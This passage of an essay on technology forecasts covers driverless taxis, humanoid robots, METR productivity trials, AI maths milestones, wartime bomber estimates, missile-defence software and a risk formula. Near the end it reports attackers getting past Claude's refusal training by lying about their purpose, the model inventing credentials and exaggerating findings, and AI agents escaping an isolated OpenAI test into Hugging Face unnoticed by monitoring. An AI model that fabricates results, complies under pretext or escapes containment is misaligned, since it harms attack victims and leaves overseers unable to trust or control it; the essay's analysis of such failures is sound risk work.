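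Waymo plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report cited by Stumpf. Its fleet grew from about 1,500 in May 2025 to 4,000 in October 2026, roughly doubling each year. At that rate it would have about 9,000 cars at the end of 2027, less than half the number planned. Waymo could grow faster, since it recently borrowed $5 billion to expand and has several carmakers to supply it.

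### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks has made his own forecasts easy to check. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about driverless cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He labelled each prediction "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

In January 2026 he judged that his predictions had held up well, and that he had been slightly too optimistic overall. For example, he had said that electric cars would not reach 30 per cent of American car sales before 2027, which some readers thought was gloomy. In 2025 electric cars made up less than 8.5 per cent of sales. He also predicted that AI's next big idea after deep learning would arrive between 2023 and 2027, though he did not know it would be the large language model.

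He admits to missing the success of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times in the eight years before his predictions and 582 times by the start of 2026. He had made no forecast about the rocket, so its success doesn't affect his score, which shows that a list of predictions can be accurate and still omit the most important development in its field.

The way Brooks worded his predictions also favours him. A prediction of "no earlier than 2036" is correct if the technology arrives in 2040, in 2400 or never. He predicted people on Mars no earlier than 2032 and a permanent colony no earlier than 2036. He now thinks both dates were wildly optimistic, yet expects to mark them as "not wrong". A forecaster who said "no earlier than" about every proposed invention would score well, because most come late or never, but would give no warning of the ones that arrive.

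Whether a prediction counts as a miss also depends on Brooks's definitions. In 2018 he said that no driverless taxi service would carry people between arbitrary points in a major city before 2032, even within a limited area. By January 2025 he accepted that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like such a service, seven or eight years early. He does not count it as a miss, because people still help the cars. That is a fair reply to companies that promised cars with no human involvement, but the taxis had already arrived for a city that has to regulate them or a driver who competes with them. It would be more accurate to say that Brooks was too pessimistic about the date but right about the reliability.

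Brooks has also had trouble predicting how fast driverless taxis would expand. Waymo served five cities at the start of 2026 and promised to reach ten by the end of the year. In his mid-year review, Brooks declared that he had been right to say driverless taxis would not reach 50 large American cities before 2028, since Waymo would have to go from ten to 50 in a single year. By September, Waymo already served 14 or 15. He will probably still be right, because Waymo would need to more than triple that number in 2027, but his argument is weaker than it was.

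Brooks attributes many mistimed predictions to people confusing four different speeds. Brooks reckons that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Improvements then appear every six months or so, and publicity spreads even faster. Wide adoption typically takes twenty years or more, even for software. Reshaping an economy has taken more than fifty years of use at scale. Someone who expects factories and households to change as fast as the six-monthly improvements appear will predict those changes far too early.

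This is a good description of driverless cars, but Brooks applies it too rigidly. When a reader asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, he replied that everyone in his historical examples had also wrongly thought their own time was different. But he chose those few examples himself, and they don't show that every later technology must spread as slowly. They are better evidence about machines that somebody has to build and maintain than about software that people can use at once on devices they already own.

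### Robots and their operators

The accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011 showed how little robots could do in a building too dangerous for people. The following year DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a contest to develop robots that could respond to disasters. In the finals, held in California in June 2015, each robot had an hour to drive a vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb some stairs.

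Only three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks. The winner, a South Korean robot called DRC-Hubo, took 44 minutes and 28 seconds, and could kneel and roll on wheels to avoid falling. Many other robots fell, and videos of them toppling beside doors and valves became popular online. Human operators guided the robots over a radio link that DARPA deliberately made unreliable, and members of one team later identified operators' mistakes as a major cause of trouble.

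Ten years later, companies were promising much more. Brooks cites the head of one humanoid robot company who expected the robots to be in 10 per cent of American households by 2030, or about 13 million homes. Brooks began building humanoids in 1992, and he says a slide he has from 1998 has pretty much the same sales pitch as today's companies.

In January 2026 he listed twelve differences between what the companies promised and what they had shown. The robots usually picked things up with a slow pinch between two fingers. Their batteries lasted minutes, and the robots could not recharge themselves or get up after a fall. Videos showed them handling objects on their own, but every live demonstration of object handling relied on a remote operator, as did the plans for using them in homes.

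Remote operation makes it hard to judge from an announcement what a robot can do on its own. At a Tesla event in October 2024, humanoid robots served drinks and chatted with guests while people elsewhere helped to control them. A year later, 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 household robot, and said that remote workers could guide it through chores it had not learned. If a person controls the robot, a demonstration shows that its motors and joints can fold a shirt, but not that its software can. The customer may still get a folded shirt, but a stranger has to be paid to operate the robot and can see into the bedroom through its camera.

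Some humanoid robots do practical work, contrary to Brooks's claim that they had not demonstrated any. Agility Robotics reported in November 2025 that its robot Digit had moved more than 100,000 plastic containers in a warehouse in Georgia. The same month, the company Figure said that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in about 1,250 hours, roughly one part every 50 seconds. These are the companies' own counts, and both jobs consist of repeating a few movements in a prepared space.

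Homes are much harder for robots than warehouses, partly because of safety. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts the power to the motors. If someone cuts the power to a robot that balances on two legs, it may fall on the person the button is meant to protect. Manufacturers can reduce the danger by making the robot lighter, but then it can't carry much or support an elderly person getting out of bed, which is one of the main reasons people give for wanting such a robot.

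In 2018 Brooks predicted that no robot before 2028 would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and using the toilet. In mid-2026 he wrote that nobody had repeatedly demonstrated a robot doing even one of these tasks. He also thinks films of robots walking around houses are misleading, because the houses are film sets with wide, clear floors and no people.

Brooks helps run a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial reason to doubt robots with legs. But some makers of humanoids have expressed similar doubts, against their own interests. At an industry meeting in late 2025, several founders tried to lower expectations. Kaan Dogrusoz of Weave Robotics said that the idea was right but the technology was not ready, and compared current humanoids with the Newton, Apple's unsuccessful handheld computer of the 1990s. Smartphones later did most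 of what Apple had wanted the Newton to do.

If the comparison is right, the companies have the date wrong. There is little reason to think that capable household robots are impossible, since human bodies already do the work within the laws of physics. Brooks does not think they are impossible either, but he expects robot hands to improve markedly by 2036 and still be pathetic compared with human ones. He also expects the successful robots to have wheels, extra arms or simple grippers and still be called "humanoids", much as "self-driving car" once meant a family car and now means a taxi. A company can then say that its old forecast came true, although it has changed what the words mean.

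### Programmers who felt faster

People can misjudge a tool even while they are using it. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. METR chose at random which of their 246 tasks they could do with AI. The programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24 per cent. It increased the time by 19 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had reduced the time by about 20 per cent.

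For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they expected to need the equivalent of 76 minutes with it, took 119, and thought they had taken 80. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting time savings of nearly 40 per cent.

The forecasts left out the work that the tools created for the programmers, who had to write instructions, wait for the results, and check and correct them. The programmers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that they had less to gain than a newcomer would.

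MacKenzie's idea that people close to a technology are less certain about it does not fit this case. The programmers saw every fault but did not know how long the same task would have taken without AI. Typing less may have made the work feel faster. A user can therefore know a tool's mistakes in detail and still be wrong about whether it helps.

The finding is now out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, begun the previous August, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers who had also taken part in the first trial needed an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits needed 4 per cent less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent said they had not submitted some tasks because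 they did not want to do them without AI. One programmer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

METR has tried other methods, but none gives a firm answer. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI model to estimate, from 5,305 records of work by seven METR staff, how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimates suggest that the staff finished their AI-assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast. The author treats this as a soft upper limit and believes the true productivity gain was substantially lower. People may use AI for jobs they would not otherwise have bothered to do.

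METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable the work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. For instance, a researcher might build an interactive chart in minutes instead of days when the project hardly needed one.

Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see the published work of two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

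The programmers of early 2025 overestimated the reliability of existing AI tools, which needed more supervision than they had allowed for. Anyone who uses the 19 per cent slowdown to predict what AI will do for programmers at the end of 2026 is likely to underestimate the tools. The slowdown applied to particular tools and people, and METR has had difficulty repeating the measurement, mainly because programmers have become so unwilling to give the tools up.

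### Mathematics ahead of schedule

Forecasts about AI and mathematics have been much too pessimistic. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school competitions. The best AI model they tried solved 6.9 per cent. Accuracy rose so slowly with model size that, if the trend continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to solve 40 per cent. Hendrycks and his colleagues called this impractical and said that researchers would probably need new ideas.

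That August, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, reported that skilled forecasters in a contest had predicted scores on MATH of 12.7 per cent by June 2022 and about 50 per cent by 2025. In June 2022 Google's model Minerva scored 50.3 per cent with 540 billion parameters, fewer than 10¹². Google had trained it on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, made it write out its reasoning step by step, and taken the most common answer from many attempts. Because of these methods, extrapolating from model size gave poor predictions. Hendrycks and colleagues had been right that progress needed new ideas, but the forecasters had expected those ideas to take longer.

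AI's results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students, also surprised forecasters. In early 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected AI to advance in sudden leaps, gave it at least a 16 per cent chance of winning a gold medal by the end of 2025. Paul Christiano, who expected smoother progress, gave it 8 per cent. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

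In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked the same kind of question of a larger group, which included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The superforecasters put the chance of gold by 2025 at 2.3 per cent and the AI experts at 8.6 per cent. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question was when AI would be able to solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize.

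| Milestone | Typical forecast | Arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Half the problems in MATH | 2025 (forecasters in 2021) | 2022 |
| Gold at the Olympiad | 2035 (superforecasters in 2022); 2030 (AI experts in 2022) | 2025 |
| A Millennium Prize problem | About 2050 (AI researchers in 2023) | 2026 |

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in November. The researchers in the survey had answered a question about their own field less than three years earlier, and their estimate was more than twenty years too late.

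The researchers also put the milestones in the wrong order. They expected a robot to be able to wire a new house by about 2040, ten years before they expected AI to solve a Millennium problem. Nobody yet sells a robot that can wire a new house.

Driving requires more reliability than mathematics does, which helps to explain the difference. If 9,999 agents fail to prove a theorem and one succeeds, a computer can check the successful proof and mathematicians can ignore the rest. A driverless taxi has to get through a junction safely almost every time, because a crash can't be ignored like a failed proof. The forecasters' pessimism might have been reasonable if mathematics had also required an AI that was right almost every time.

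Forecasters in the earlier cases had left out faults, whereas these forecasters did not allow for faults being fixed. A person who knew exactly how badly language models did arithmetic in 2021 would still have made a poor forecast by assuming that the faults would last.

### Famous failures and complete lists

The forecasts about translation, driverless cars and humanoids are famous because they failed, so they are weak evidence that people nearly always expect too much of technology. Once a forecast comes true, it soon seems too obvious to repeat. In 1945, for example, Arthur C. Clarke proposed using satellites in a fixed position above the Earth to relay broadcasts around the world. Millions of homes have since received television this way, but few people now recall his proposal.

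People also invent failed predictions. Historians have found no good evidence that Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. The quote has survived because it is funny and suits anyone who wants to mock caution about a new product.

A sceptic can therefore assemble a convincing list from Dostert, Ford and the household robots, and an enthusiast can do the same with Bar-Hillel, the MATH forecasts and the Olympiad. Neither list shows how often forecasts are right, because both people knew the results before choosing their examples.

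A better method is to score every item on a list of predictions written in advance. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. It included pocket phones and the widespread use of computers in business, but also months-long human hibernation and artificial moons to light the night. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel judge how the predictions turned out.

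The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be both good and timely, but the figure for computers and communications was about 80 per cent. Albright suggested that these did well because they rested on long, steady trends, as electronic parts kept getting cheaper and more powerful. The result depends on the panel's judgement of rather vague predictions, and two authors are a small sample of forecasters. But the assessment includes the successes that a collection of famous blunders leaves out, and it shows that accuracy can differ greatly between fields even when the same people make the forecasts.

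The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar split when it checked the forecasts from its 2022 tournament that had come due by 2025. Participants had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so than the AI experts. They overestimated progress in some climate technologies, such as green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. These technologies need large plants, cheap electricity and customers, and they face the same kinds of problems as the chemical plants in RAND's study.

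Three years is a short test, and questions that can be settled early may not be typical of the rest. Still, the participants answered before anyone knew the results, and the institute scored both their failures and their successes. Their forecasts were too high for hydrogen and too low for AI, so lowering them all by the same amount would have made the AI forecasts worse.

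## How leaving out faults changes a risk estimate

Someone who expects too much of a new machine may overestimate or underestimate its danger, depending on what the machine does when it fails. A bomb that fails to explode usually hurts nobody, but a brake that fails can kill everyone in the car. Leaving out these faults therefore makes the estimated risk too high for the bomb and too low for the car. A short formula shows which error to expect in a given case.

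### The direction of the error

Let *b* be the chance that people build a technology and use it, and *w* the chance that it then works as imagined. If it works, the chance of harm is *h*₁, and if it doesn't, the chance of harm is *h*₂. (These are the two kinds of harm that Karpf wants people to keep apart.) The risk is

*R* = *b*[*wh*₁ + (1 − *w*)*h*₂]

A person who imagines the technology without faults sets *w* to 1, which puts the idealised capability into the threat model with no capability discount. The term with *h*₂ disappears and the estimate becomes *bh*₁. The error is the difference between this flawless estimate and the full one:

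*bh*₁ − *R* = *b*(1 − *w*)(*h*₁ − *h*₂)

Neither *b* nor 1 − *w* can be negative, so the direction of the error depends only on *h*₁ and *h*₂. The estimate that assumes no faults is too high if the technology is more dangerous when it works, and too low if it is more dangerous when it fails.

Suppose there is an even chance that a company will build and sell a new machine, so *b* = 0.5. There is a one in five chance that it will then work as imagined (*w* = 0.2), and a working machine has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster (*h*₁ = 0.1). The flawless estimate is 5 per cent. The full estimate depends on what a faulty machine does:

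| Chance of disaster if the machine fails (*h*₂) | Flawless estimate | Full estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 5 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 5 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 15 per cent | 5 per cent | 7 per cent |

The machine is equally unreliable in every row, so showing that it will fail four times out of five does not by itself show that people exaggerate its danger.

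The flawless estimate can be at most 1/*w* times too high, which is five times in this example, but there is no such limit on how far it can be too low. It reaches the maximum overestimate when a faulty machine does no harm at all. For an underestimate, suppose a working machine has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster and a faulty one has a 15 per cent chance. The flawless estimate is then 0.05 per cent and the full one about 6 per cent, which is 120 times as high.

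The formula omits the states between working exactly as imagined and failing outright, where most machines fall, so a careful analyst would add terms for them. If the harms differ in size, the analyst can replace *h*₁ and *h*₂ with the average loss in each case. The formula also treats *b* as fixed, although people who forget a machine's faults will often exaggerate the chance that anyone will build it. However, *b* can be high even when *w* is low, because customers buy machines they believe will work. For Theranos's customers, almost all the danger came from the *h*₂ term.

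### Bombers before 1939

In the 1920s and 1930s, many people in Britain expected the next war to begin with a huge fleet of bombers attacking London. Airminded's *Facing Armageddon* (2008) describes their belief in a "knock-out blow", in which explosives, fire and poison gas would kill or injure hundreds of thousands within days and force the government to surrender.

Officials turned this fear into casualty estimates. Richard Titmuss later traced the origin of these estimates in the official history of Britain's wartime social services, beginning with the chapter *The Expected Attack* (1950). German aircraft had raided London sixteen times by night and twice by day in 1917 and 1918. The night raids caused 52 casualties per ton of bombs, and the day raids caused 121. In 1924 the Air Staff, the planners of the Royal Air Force, decided to assume 50 casualties per ton in densely populated areas,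 a third of them deaths.

The planners also estimated how many tons of bombs would fall, and in this estimate they did allow for faults. In 1937 they expected Germany to have 1,710 bombers by the spring of 1939, which together could carry 2,250 tons a day. They subtracted a third for bombers that Germany would send to France, and more for fighters, ground defences, bad weather and forced landings. These deductions cut the estimate by about 70 per cent, to 644 tons a day.

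The figure of 50 casualties per ton received much less scrutiny. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments did not know where it had come from, according to Titmuss's next chapter, *The Expected Consequences*, but they kept multiplying each new tonnage by it. These officials were in MacKenzie's certainty trough, since they relied on a number others had produced and could not see how weak its basis was. One department later raised the rate to 72 because of reports from Barcelona, where 42 tons of bombs had caused about 3,000 casualties in March 1938.

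In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated Britain's planning for war, assumed that a 60-day attack might kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. The Home Office considered mass burials and burning bodies in lime, because coffins would have needed 20 million square feet of timber a month. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms.

Bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war (Titmuss, *Arithmetic of Stress*), a tenth of the number the committee had expected in two months. At 50 casualties per ton, the committee's forecast implies about 36,000 tons of bombs. Germany dropped roughly twice as much on the United Kingdom, about 71,000 tons, but over more than five years. Its heaviest raids were also much lighter than planners had feared. They thought London might receive nearly 10,000 tons in the first fortnight,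 more than piloted aircraft dropped on the city in the entire war.

The Air Staff's casualty rate was also too high. In the raids of 1940 and 1941, each ton of bombs dropped on a large city killed or injured between 15 and 20 people. By coincidence, the rate for Britain as a whole in the First World War had been 16. The Air Staff reasonably used the higher London figure because bombs are deadlier in crowded streets, but that figure came from very few raids.

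These numbers do not measure exactly how far the planners overrated the bomber, partly because the forecast changed what happened. Fear of air raids led the government to build shelters and move people out of the cities. Casualties per ton fell steeply even a few miles from the centre of London, so evacuation must have saved many lives. Germany also did not attack at the outbreak of war, which gave Britain another year to prepare. Titmuss gives these reasons some weight, but he also blames uncritical use of old evidence, a lack of research on explosives and an exaggerated belief in German air power.

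The planners also made a large error in the opposite direction by giving little thought to people who would survive but lose their homes. They had thought of bombs mainly as a way to kill people and cause panic. On average, a ton of explosive in a built-up area destroyed ten houses, made another 25 temporarily uninhabitable and slightly damaged 80. For each civilian who died, 35 lost the use of their homes. By June 1941 about 2.25 million people had been homeless at some point, and the scale of the problem surprised the authorities.

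The bomber did not work as imagined, because Britain neither panicked nor surrendered. But *h*₂ was far from zero, and much of it was harm that nobody had planned for. A lower forecast of deaths would have been more accurate, but it would have given planners no reason to prepare more beds for the homeless.

Exaggerating the bomber's power did harm before the war began, because an enemy gains from a weapon that his opponents overrate, even if he never uses it. Churchill later wrote that ministers had to imagine frightful slaughter in London if they quarrelled with Hitler.

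### Novices and AI in a biology laboratory

AI models have outscored human experts in written biology tests, and many people worry that the models could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much the models helped with practical work. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Each person had eight weeks to work through a set of laboratory tasks.

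Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core tasks. The difference could easily be due to chance. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so the filters do not explain the result.

Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of the people with AI would succeed, or about 21 people, and 12 per cent of the others. They therefore expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25. The trial can't rule that out, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. But the forecasters greatly overestimated how many people would finish. A threat model that took their 27 per cent as the success rate of a novice with AI would have used a rate about five times too high for these people, tasks and models.

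Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without AI, who could only imagine using it, became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it learned its faults and came to think it was helping less. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

The result is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further, even when they did not finish.

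Applying the result to the models of late 2026 would also be a mistake. Hong and colleagues point out that more specialised biology models have since reduced some kinds of error, and that people are likely to get better at using AI. They warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst a leading model could do. The trial shows that a high score in a written test was a poor guide to practical help in mid-2025, but not how long that remained true.

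### Espionage with an unreliable model

In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic discovered that a group was using its Claude models to break into other organisations' computers. The company believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group attacked about 30 targets and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the practical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

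The model often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

An analyst who imagined a flawless attacker would have expected 30 successful break-ins. If the handful of successful break-ins was about five, the real success rate was about one in six, and this analyst's estimate would have been six times too high. Another analyst might have reasoned that a model that invents passwords is useless to a spy, expected no break-ins, and left the victims unprepared.

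The model's faults did not protect everybody, because most of its mistakes barely slowed the attackers, who could throw away a false password and try something else. As before, the chance to try again made up for failures, which the attackers caught with their own checks. But trying again still carried some risk, because the attack went on long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection systems, and the company then banned the accounts.

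Outsiders have questioned the claim that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic has a commercial reason to describe its model as powerful, especially since it recommends the same model for defence. Its admission that the model made things up is easier to believe, because it makes the product look worse. For a risk estimate, the number of successful break-ins matters more than the model's share of the work.

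Claude was unreliable for Anthropic as well as for the attackers. Anthropic had trained Claude to avoid harmful work, but the attackers got past that training by lying about who they were and what the work was for. A threat model that included every mistake Claude made while spying, but assumed it would always refuse to spy, would have put the risk at zero.

### Why assuming a flawless safeguard always understates risk

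A safeguard is anything that makes harm less likely when it works, such as a lock, an alarm or an off-switch, so *h*₁ is smaller than *h*₂. The error in the flawless estimate, *b*(1 − *w*)(*h*₁ − *h*₂), is therefore negative whenever people use the safeguard and it can fail, which means the estimate is too low. For attackers' tools, by contrast, the direction of the error has to be worked out case by case.

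An analyst who assumes a perfect safeguard will also miss any mistake about the attacker, because the estimated risk is zero regardless. Suppose a burglar's tool opens a door 20 per cent of the time, and the building's alarm fails to bring the police 30 per cent of the time. If the two are independent, an attempted burglary succeeds 6 per cent of the time. An analyst who assumes a flawless tool but a realistic alarm gets 30 per cent, which is five times too high. An analyst who assumes both are flawless gets zero, so overestimating the tool does not offset overestimating the alarm.

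Faith in a safeguard can also make people take more risks. Suppose a country has a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear war in some period, and builds a shield that would protect it 80 per cent of the time. If nobody's behaviour changes, the chance of a devastating attack falls to 0.2 per cent. But if leaders trust the shield so much that they let the chance of war rise to 6 per cent, the chance of a devastating attack is 1.2 per cent, higher than it was without the shield. In general, a safeguard with reliability *s* increases the risk if faith in it makes the danger more than 1/(1 − *s*) times as likely, or more than five times as likely for this shield.

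### Parnas on missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), studied a system of sensors and weapons, many of them in orbit, that would shoot down Soviet missiles. Computers would have to detect the launch, track thousands of objects, tell warheads from decoys and assign a weapon to each target.

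David Parnas, a computer scientist with more than eight years' experience of software for military aircraft, joined a panel that advised the programme on computing. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and sent eight short essays with his letter. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) argued that nobody would ever have good reason to trust the programme's software. He said he did not object to weapons research in general.

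Programmers would have to make assumptions about how enemy missiles and decoys look to the sensors and how they move. The Soviet Union could change their appearance and movement on the day of the attack, so the programmers could not know whether they had written the right program. They also could not test it in realistic conditions without a nuclear war. Programmers usually make military software reliable by correcting it in the field. The US Navy flew programmers to ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers. A nuclear war would be over too quickly for programmers to correct the software.

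Testing parts of the program would help less than it does in other kinds of engineering. If a bridge holds ten-ton and thirty-ton lorries, an engineer can be fairly sure it will hold a twenty-ton one, because small changes in load cause small changes in strain. But in software, a tiny change in the data can send a program down a path that nobody has tested, and a large program has far too many paths to test them all.

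Parnas had seen engineers design systems that keep working when parts of them fail, but only when the engineers could predict the likely failures from experience, failures were rare and independent, and the system had spare capacity and flexible deadlines. In a nuclear attack, the enemy would deliberately destroy sensors and communication links, perhaps many at once.

He concluded that Americans could never be confident that they had succeeded. The shield might have worked perfectly the first time, but leaders would have had to make decisions before the war without knowing *w*.

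Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) accepted that software was the missile defence programme's greatest problem, but judged that engineers could develop what it needed within several years. The group proposed changing the rest of the system to suit the software. Earlier plans had required close coordination between all the weapons and sensors. The group preferred to let the parts work more independently, so that engineers could test small parts and infer how the whole would perform. It also thought designers should plan the weapons and software together, because leaving the software until last might make it impossible to get right at any price.

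The group also aimed lower than Reagan had. It only needed early versions in the 1990s to stop enough warheads to make a Soviet planner unsure whether an attack would succeed, and did not expect them to be nearly perfect. Much of the dispute was therefore about what it means for a shield to work. A shield that stopped half the warheads might make an attacker hesitate, but it would not make nuclear weapons obsolete.

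John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, drafted a different reply, *Computing for SDI* (1985). He argued that no principle of computer science limits how large a reliable program can be, and that engineers could test the software in simulations harsher than a real attack and prove mathematically that parts of it were correct. His example was AT&T's program for electronic telephone switching, which was about as long as the one SDI was expected to need and worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. He also noted that the devices meant to help Soviet missiles get through would depend on software that was hard to debug.

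People who list the faults of a missile shield often assume that the missiles will work perfectly. Soviet missiles, like the shield, would have faced their first full-scale test in the war itself. But the missiles did not need to be as reliable as the shield, because the Soviet Union could launch thousands of warheads, lose most of them, and still destroy many cities.

The telephone example is weaker. Callers do not design their calls to defeat the exchange, and if it breaks down, engineers can repair it and customers can call again. In January 1990, a software fault disrupted AT&T's long-distance service for about nine hours. The company fixed the fault and carried on, which Parnas said nobody could do in a nuclear war.

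In October 1985 Parnas debated the question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with two members of the panel, Charles Seitz and Danny Cohen. Seitz argued that engineers could organise the software as a hierarchy of separate modules, which would make it easier to build and test. In *"Star Wars" Revisited*, Bowyer (2002) judged that Seitz had not refuted Parnas, because he had explained how to build the system but not how anyone could find out that it would meet its requirements. When Cohen gave the space shuttle as an example of complex software that worked, Parnas replied that the president can't telephone Moscow to delay a war in the way that NASA can delay a launch.

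The panel's best reply was that small tests could reveal how the whole shield would perform. This works if the parts fail independently. If each of 1,000 warheads has an independent 10 per cent chance of getting past the shield, about 100 will get through, and the number will vary little between attacks. But if all the shield's weapons run the same program, one unexpected decoy might get every warhead past them. If that happened in one attack out of ten, and the shield stopped every warhead in the other nine, the average would still be 100. This shield would probably look better in small tests, stopping every warhead while the one with independent failures stopped about 90 per cent, because the testers would not know which decoy to use.

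The disagreement continued for years. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), written for the US Congress, examined the software problem again. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, it found a significant chance that software faults would make the shield fail catastrophically. The foundation, which supported missile defence, rejected this and argued that using several means of communication would make the system harder to disrupt. That would help against jamming, but not if every message carried the same wrong instruction.

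The United States never built the shield Reagan had described, so nobody learned how it would have performed. Bowyer notes that some of Reagan's supporters defend the programme anyway, because they believe trying to match it weakened the Soviet Union. In 2001 Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, similarly argued that even a missile defence that did not work properly would make an enemy hesitate. Both arguments may be correct, but they don't justify assuming a working shield when estimating how many people would survive an attack.

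### Safeguards and arguments that fail together

Engineers often use several safeguards so that if one fails, another can still protect people. If each of two safeguards fails one time in 20 and the failures are independent, both fail together one time in 400. But if a single cause disables both, they fail together one time in 20, and the second safeguard adds no protection. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes a double failure in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI thought it had isolated for a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers in charge.

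An argument that something is safe can also fail. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is correct only if the report's reasoning is sound. If *A* means that the argument is sound and *X* means that the catastrophe happens, the full probability is

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*)*P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*)*P*(not *A*)

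This is the earlier formula applied to an argument instead of a machine, with *b* equal to 1. Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in 1,000. The second term is then one in a million, and the full probability is about 1,000 times the figure in the report.

The chance that the report contains a serious flaw is probably higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite hospital studies in which staff made mistakes in about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses, even though the calculations were simple and the staff had strong reasons to get them right.

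Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, doubt about an argument can lower a risk estimate as easily as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. Doubt makes little difference to moderate estimates. In their example, it might change 10 per cent to 10.001 per cent. It would lower an estimate close to 100 per cent, so a confident prediction of disaster should be adjusted for doubt in the same way as a confident promise of safety.

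The size of the correction depends a lot on a guess about what happens if the argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider as their test case. A mistake in one proof of the collider's safety would not in itself mean that the collider had a one in 1,000 chance of destroying the Earth. If the chance after such a mistake were one in 100 million, the correction would add 1 per cent to the original estimate of one in a billion. Their calculation shows that a very low estimate needs support from outside the argument that produced it, but the true risk can't be calculated this way.

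A second argument can provide that support if it does not depend on the first. If each argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both fail is still one in 1,000, the total probability of catastrophe falls to about two in a billion. But two teams that use the same textbook or the same faulty measurement can easily make the same mistake.

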